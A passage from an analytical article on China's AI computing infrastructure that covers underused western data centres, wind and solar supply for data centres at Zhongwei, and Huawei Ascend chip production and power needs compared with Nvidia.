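Zhongwei's reported computing capacity looks too high. The company that supplies its green power expects the whole cluster, including planned additions, to need about 260 MW on average. Data centres in Ulanqab, a single city in Inner Mongolia, drew more than 900 MW in the first half of 2026, yet all of Inner Mongolia reports only 28% more computing capacity than Zhongwei. Zhongwei may be counting simpler calculations, or chips that aren't running yet. Halving its figure would lower the remote share to 32–37%.

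Irene and Nick are right that most Chinese computing is not in the remote west, but the programme's remote hubs hold at least a third of the total, so "fake" is too strong. New building is also more concentrated in the west than existing capacity. China Daily reports that Morgan Stanley expects remote regions to account for about 70% of new data-centre orders, with 2.4 GW in 2026 and 3.3 GW in 2027.

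### Empty racks and idle servers

Reports of idle data centres in the west began before the programme did. Zhongwei's data centres were two-thirds idle in 2021, according to Groenewegen-Lau. The Strategist puts utilisation at some western centres as low as 20–30%, without giving a year. Irene and Nick quote a state newspaper's account of an AI computing centre more than 20 km outside a western city. Fewer than half of its racks were full, and the servers in them ran at under 30% of capacity. At the end of 2024 China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation, and companies and local governments were building or planning nearly 400 more.

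Utilisation can mean two things. An official glossary on the Beijing city government's website defines it as the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks, which is a measure of occupancy. A rack counts as in use even if its servers have little to do. Multiplying occupancy by server use gives the share of a centre's potential that does useful work:

share in use = rack occupancy × server use

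For the centre outside the western city, that is less than 50% × 30%, or under 15%.

Beijing responded by demanding utilisation of at least 60% everywhere, and told cities not to add large data centres while their existing ones were below 50%. If officials apply the glossary's definition of utilisation, operators can meet both thresholds by installing servers that nobody uses.

These racks are empty because some local governments built before finding customers and because skilled staff were scarce, not because power was lacking. In Hami a local official described "machines 'waiting for' people". Many western centres also hold ordinary servers of little use for AI, a problem that an industry ministry newspaper was still reporting in March 2026. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) found that use of AI centres varied widely, especially among those built by local governments and state-owned companies.

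Customers elsewhere can't easily use the spare capacity either. The government has built a national platform to send work to data centres with spare capacity, but at the end of 2025 it could schedule only 110,000 petaflops, or 7% of the country's AI computing. It monitors far more, about 72% of the total by March 2026 according to CGTN (2026), but it can't necessarily send work to the servers it monitors.

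More recent evidence points to much stronger demand, at least in the best locations:

- Racks in Horinger New Area, near Inner Mongolia's capital, are about 76% full, according to a report that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses in its estimates.
- Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years.
- China's daily use of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, rose more than 1,400-fold in two years, according to Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026).
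- Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 TWh of electricity in 2025, and Xinhua reports an estimate of 9 TWh for 2026.

Electricity use is the best of these indicators. Token figures cover the whole country, and more efficient models can process more tokens on the same chips. Capacity figures show how much computing power companies have installed, not how much they use, and officials may also have changed how they count it. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) gives a national total of 780,000 petaflops in August 2025. Construction alone is unlikely to explain the rise to 1.59 million four months later. Empty racks use no electricity, so a doubling in Ulanqab's consumption makes it unlikely that the city's data centres are mostly empty. It doesn't prove that their chips are busy all day, because idle servers also use some electricity.

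By late 2026, Inner Mongolia's large AI sites were no longer idle, but many smaller local-government projects and older centres with ordinary servers probably still were. In June 2026 Chongqing's city government was still ordering a marked increase in the use of the city's general-purpose computing. Even Hohhot, which includes Horinger, still needed to improve utilisation, according to Zheng and Mou's *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* (2026).

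### Zhongwei's sun and wind

Zhongwei, on the edge of the Tengger Desert, is a test of how far a data centre can run on its own wind and solar power. In May 2026 a 500 MW solar farm began to supply a China Mobile data centre there over dedicated lines, an arrangement that Chinese planners call green direct connection. A 1.5 GW wind farm about 40 km to the south was due to join the grid in September. Together, the plants' operator says, they can meet the cluster's annual demand of 2.29 TWh, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). The average load is:

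2,290,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 261 MW

Over a year, the two plants should generate more electricity than the cluster uses. The solar farm is expected to generate 0.97 TWh, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). The wind farm would have to supply the other 1.32 TWh, which it could do at an average of only 10% of its maximum output. At 23%, which is more typical of Chinese wind farms, it would generate about 3 TWh, and the two plants together would produce 1.7 times what the cluster needs.

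But the servers need power every hour. The table shows three invented but plausible hours, with the load held at 261 MW.

| Hour | Solar (MW) | Wind (MW) | Total (MW) | Surplus or shortfall (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny noon, light wind | 400 | 150 | 550 | +289 |
| Breezy night | 0 | 450 | 450 | +189 |
| Still night | 0 | 75 | 75 | −186 |

The average output over these hours is 358 MW, well above the load, but on the still night the cluster has less than a third of the power it needs. Covering a 14-hour winter night like that one would take 2.6 gigawatt-hours of battery storage. Covering three days with no sun or wind would take almost 19 gigawatt-hours.

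The grid can fill such gaps more cheaply, but it has to keep enough capacity ready to supply the full 261 MW in an hour with no sun or wind. A direct connection can therefore greatly reduce the energy that a data centre takes from the grid over a year, while hardly reducing the firm capacity that the grid must hold for it.

An engineer on the project told People's Daily that wind would take over from solar to give "round-the-clock coverage", and that operators could match computing work to the available power. Operators can postpone some training jobs, but they have little reason to do so often, because electricity is a small part of their costs and they earn no revenue from idle chips.

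China Mobile's centre got more than 80% of its electricity from green sources in August, before the wind farm was due to start. A solar farm alone can't supply that share to servers that run all night, so some of the electricity must have been green power from the grid or been counted as green because of purchased certificates.

### Computing as a customer for surplus power

The national energy plan for 2026–2030, published in late June 2026, extends this approach to the whole country. Damien Ma found that it treats "computing power" as a source of electricity demand that planners should connect to clean energy, whereas the previous plan listed data centres as infrastructure to build. The new plan also mentions green direct connection for the first time. Ma thinks Beijing wants data centres to use surplus wind and solar power in the west, where the grid discards the most. That would also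 give Chinese solar manufacturers more customers at home at a time when their exports annoy other governments.

Data centres are an awkward match for surplus solar power, because they also add to demand on winter evenings, when the grid has the least spare power. The plan works better where wind and solar complement each other. Officials in Ulanqab say that the land around one industrial park has room for 10 GW of wind and solar, enough to generate more than 30 TWh a year. That is over three times what the city's computing industry is expected to use in 2026, but the park is still expected to get up to a fifth of its electricity from other sources.

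Plentiful power alone won't lead companies to fill the sites. Damien Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American technology companies spent about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese ones. He suggests that Chinese companies spend less partly because they rely on state-backed data centres.

Power is tighter in the big eastern cities. Data centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen strain local grids that depend heavily on coal, according to The Strategist. In 2026 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization began checking computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks against mandatory energy limits. A standard rack in Chinese statistics is 2.5 kilowatts, so the checks apply to sites with a capacity of just over two megawatts or more. The limits are on efficiency and don't mean that Shanghai has run out of electricity.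 But a company that wants several hundred megawatts for AI training has good reason to look inland, where the longer network delay will rarely matter to its work.

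## How much computing China gets from its electricity

A megawatt runs much less AI computing in a Chinese data centre than in an American one. The best-documented Chinese example is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Huawei doesn't publish a chip count for it, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling towers in satellite photographs and used the amount of heat the towers could remove to estimate 286 MW of IT power for four buildings. Epoch AI, which published their work, reduces this to 216 MW because only about 76% of the area's racks are full. Three of the buildings, totalling 170 MW, were running by August 2026.

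Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these equal 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning they have the same peak arithmetic speed as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. The uncertainty range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

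### Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye compare Horinger with Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee. The American figures are firmer because they are based partly on chip and power numbers in a company filing, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 | 0.85 |
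| Horinger, August 2026 | 170 | 81,000 | 476 | 2.1 |
| Horinger's sixth building, planned for 2028 | 135 | 37,000 | 274 | 3.6 |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity. If its chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2, Horinger could run about 200,000 H100-equivalents on the same 170 MW. That would still be less than a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity, so Colossus 2 leads because it has more power as well as more efficient chips.

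Horinger and Colossus 2 are both near the top of their national rankings. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Colossus 2 has fallen to second place by power, behind the 1,037 MW site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

The sixth building looks worse than the existing ones because Epoch expects it to use the Ascend 950DT, a newer chip with a lower peak arithmetic speed than the 910C. Huawei shrank the processor, probably because smaller pieces of silicon are less likely to contain a defect. The 950DT has faster memory, though, which the H100-equivalent measure doesn't include.

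### Why Huawei can't make more chips

An AI chip needs very fast memory to feed data to its processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacks of memory placed beside the processor. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the months before the rule took effect. Epoch AI, in a study of Huawei's plans to 2031, expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

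The study estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory that is easier to get
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs, with smuggled HBM

Only 16% of these chips depend on HBM that China can make itself. The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. However, Epoch's total matches what Huawei expected, according to the Wall Street Journal.

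Huawei's 1.5 million chips provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would produce a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, that percentage would rise only to 6%.

Processors are less scarce than memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Ascend production needs 20,000 at most. But export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the Taiwanese company TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Older processes also tend to use more energy for each calculation, which partly explains Horinger's poor result.

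Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that the supply of its Ascend AI chips fell far short of domestic demand and urged suppliers to produce more, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Quoted prices for the Ascend 950DT rose by 20–50% in two months, mainly because high-bandwidth memory became more expensive. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had already sold out by August. The price rises are hard to reconcile with the view of Alibaba Cloud's Wang Chaoyang that the main shortage has moved from processors to power, though that may be true at particular sites.

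DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. The cluster would need 285 MW at about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, the rate Epoch assumes for Horinger's sixth building.

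### The power that Huawei's chips need

The power needed for a whole year of Huawei's production follows from the Horinger figures:

880,000 × 2.1 kW = 1.8 GW

880,000 × 3.6 kW = 3.2 GW

The lower figure applies if all the chips are as efficient as those now at Horinger, and the higher figure applies if they are all like those planned for the sixth building. Epoch's production mix gives about 2.7 GW. Cooling and other overheads add up to 40% at peak, which brings the range to 2.6–4.4 GW.

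Huawei's chips would take less than 5% of the roughly 100 GW of effective capacity that China expected to add in 2026. If they ran at full power all year, they would use at most 39 TWh, or 0.4% of China's electricity. Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the AI computing that Chinese companies produce, so chips from all Chinese companies would need 3–6 GW.

The uncertainty about Horinger doesn't change this. If the site had only 36,000 H100-equivalents on its 170 MW, each would need 4.7 kW, and the AI chips Huawei makes in a year would need 4.2 GW before cooling. The campus that the energy company Envision opened in Ulanqab in August has a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Two or three campuses of that size could house all of those chips.

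Power is scarce in America partly because American companies can buy so many AI chips. At Colossus 2's rate, Nvidia's 2026 output needs almost 20 GW before cooling. Nvidia sells those chips around the world, but a large share goes to American companies, and the US grid is adding only about 15 GW of firm capacity a year for all its customers.

### Whether cheap power makes up for weaker chips

The usual comparison is between two large computing systems from 2025, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Huawei's system links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's links 72 much stronger chips in one rack. Huawei's has about 1.7 times the computing speed but uses 3.9 times the power.

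The Weijin Research article that Rui Ma published turns this into 1.87 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for Huawei and 0.81 for Nvidia. With its electricity prices of 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9.1 in America, the sum is:

electricity cost per operation = energy per operation × price of electricity

(1.87 ÷ 0.81) × (5.6 ÷ 9.1) = 1.42

The Chinese operator therefore pays about 1.4 times as much as an American one for the electricity each calculation uses. The article at one point calls this "140% more", which would mean 2.4 times as much, but Ma's own summary correctly puts it at around 140% of the American level.

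The efficiency gap may be slightly larger than the 2.3 times that Tom's Hardware reported from SemiAnalysis's comparison in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The subtitle of the original comparison, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), gives Huawei's computing per watt as 2.6 times lower, which would raise the Chinese cost to 1.6 times the American one. Epoch's estimates for Horinger and Colossus 2, made by a different method, differ by a factor of 2.5.

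A Chinese site that needs 2.3 times as much power per operation would have to pay 3.9 cents to match the American average cost. The 5.6 cents already includes a subsidy, but some sites may pay less. Subsidies for Chinese chips cover up to half of a centre's electricity bill. If a centre paid Ulanqab's usual five cents and got half of it back, its electricity would cost about a third less per operation than the American average. But local governments would be paying for part of the inefficiency, and the site would still need 2.3 times as much power.

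Huawei's newer chips may have narrowed the gap with Nvidia's for inference. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimated that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300, while the 910C uses about three times as much. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. The 950DT's memory is half as fast as the GB300's, and the gap in arithmetic is much larger.

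The claim of equal efficiency is hard to reconcile with Epoch's power figures. Cunningham also found that one GB300 handles about three times as much inference as a 950DT, so the 950DT would have to draw about a third as much power to use the same energy per token. Epoch's figures imply about 1.8 kilowatts per 950DT at Horinger and 2.15 kilowatts per Nvidia chip at Colossus 2, including servers and networking. At those power levels, the 950DT uses 2.6 times as much energy per token. Cunningham may have counted less of the surrounding equipment than Epoch did.

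The table applies the same two electricity prices to each estimate.

| Comparison | Energy used by Huawei (Nvidia = 1) | Chinese electricity cost (US = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 and GB200, peak arithmetic | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 910C and GB300, inference (Cunningham) | 3 | 1.8 |
| 950DT and GB300, inference (Cunningham) | 1 | 0.6 |
| 950DT and GB300, inference (with Epoch's power figures) | 2.6 | 1.6 |
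| 950DT and GB300, training (with Epoch's power figures) | 7–8 | 4–5 |

Chinese chips compare worst in training, which requires heavy arithmetic and constant communication between chips. Cunningham estimated that the GB300 was eight to ten times ahead of either Huawei chip in training. Cheap power might give China an advantage in inference on its newest chips, but it is not nearly enough to make up the difference in training.

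### Electricity in the total bill

Even a large difference in electricity cost has little effect on the total cost of building and running a data centre. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimated that total for a 400 MW data centre run for three years.

| | China, CloudMatrix 384 | US, GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $2.4 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Computing hardware | $4.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
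| Electricity | $0.35 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Staff | $0.03 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Total | $6.9 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Usable computing (petaflops) | 128,000 | 248,000 |
| Cost per petaflop | $54,000 | $42,000 |

Electricity is about 5% of the Chinese total but about 90% of the running costs, so the planning agency's 70% is quite believable.

The Chinese centre is cheaper to build and run, but each unit of usable computing costs about 30% more. Even if its electricity were free, each unit would still cost 23% more. Cheaper construction saves the Chinese owner far more than cheaper power does.

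ChinaTalk warns that hardware prices are uncertain, and its figures look low. Epoch uses $38 billion per gigawatt for Horinger, Colossus 2 and Ulanqab, apparently as a standard rate. At that price, electricity would be only 2–3% of the Chinese centre's three-year cost.

### Three million H200s

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip with the H100's arithmetic speed and faster memory. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire concluded that buying three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. On Epoch's later estimates, those chips would provide 3.4 times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

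ChinaTalk puts a server with eight H200s at 10.6 kilowatts, including its share of networking. Three million chips would therefore need:

3,000,000 ÷ 8 × 10.6 kW = 4.0 GW

Cooling could raise that to 5.6 GW, still a small part of the effective capacity China adds in a year. China would have enough power nationally, though finding enough suitable buildings and substations would take some work. This supports Dwarkesh Patel's argument for export controls, since China could power nearly every chip it imported.

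Nvidia has sold few H200 chips to China. Washington has allowed limited exports to some Chinese customers since February 2026, but Nvidia hasn't sold all the chips that the licences cover. Huxiu reports that these shipments brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, or under $890 million. At about $27,000 a chip, based on ChinaTalk's price for a board of eight, that is at most 33,000 chips. Nvidia says it currently has no competitive product that both governments would approve for wide sale in China, and its next forecast includes no revenue from Chinese data-centre computing.

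Nvidia also told investors that its absence from China helps competitors win customers and developers, and Huang makes a similar argument against the controls. Huawei's chips are sold out, which gives that argument some support. But Huawei's suppliers can't meet existing demand, so extra customers do little to raise its output in the short run.

The chip shortage also holds down Chinese investment, so cheaper electricity would do little to close the spending gap with American companies. According to McGuire, American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs projected a ninefold gap by 2027. McGuire attributes the gap mainly to Chinese companies being unable to get enough chips to fill more buildings. ChinaTalk notes that Tencent, one of the largest, cut its capital spending by 25% in a year for that reason.

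### What plentiful power makes possible

China's power supply lets its companies use chips that would be hard to justify where electricity is scarce. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* describes the trade-off: "China buys more electricity, America buys more density and efficiency."

Chinese companies are getting real results from domestic chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham found the claim technically plausible and estimated that the final run took about 33 days. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that a fleet of that size would draw only 23 MW and could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its later-stage training.

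The initial training of a leading model is harder. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a run, according to Epoch AI. Much of the difficulty was with Huawei's software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* had predicted that Chinese developers would still prefer Western chips for training where they could get them. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

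Cunningham estimated that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, the Huawei run would use around 105 gigawatt-hours, which costs about $6 million at the subsidised Chinese price. At Epoch's assumed price of $20,000 each, the chips would cost about $1 billion. The extra electricity is affordable, but the longer training time is a more serious problem because the chips can't be used for anything else for seven weeks.

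Huang suggested that China could use four or ten times as many weak chips, but to match Nvidia's 2026 output, Huawei would have to make about 39 million Ascends instead of 1.5 million. Those chips would need 48–83 GW before cooling and up to 116 GW with it, about as much effective capacity as China adds in a year for all uses. China's surplus could therefore support a very large number of inefficient chips, but at that scale power would become a constraint in China too.

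Huawei is trying to get there sooner. It will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, 2026, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*). The 960DT is three quarters ahead of the old schedule, but Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), and an earlier launch does not increase the supply of memory.

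Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow quickly. In 2026, Nvidia had 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories could supply to Huawei, and the ratio should fall to 11 by 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's computing per gigabyte of memory should rise from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's, because Nvidia's processors are improving faster. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its 2028 output would be about one million H100-equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times that much memory, which Epoch considers implausible, would raise Huawei's output to 11% of Nvidia's.

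In Epoch's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At Horinger's present and planned efficiency, they would need 25–65 GW before cooling. China could probably supply that from its reserves and new plants, while an American company with equally inefficient chips would need all the firm capacity the US currently adds in two to four years. Huawei's chips should be more efficient by then, which would reduce both the power they need and the value of China's advantage.

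Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuitry to get around SMIC's limits, but the first Ascend with this design isn't due until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship a stacked chip two years earlier, on a much more advanced process. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing after 2030 if it masters advanced lithography while American power shortages get worse. Epoch also expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive only after 2030, so this is possible, but only if the American shortage lasts at least that long.
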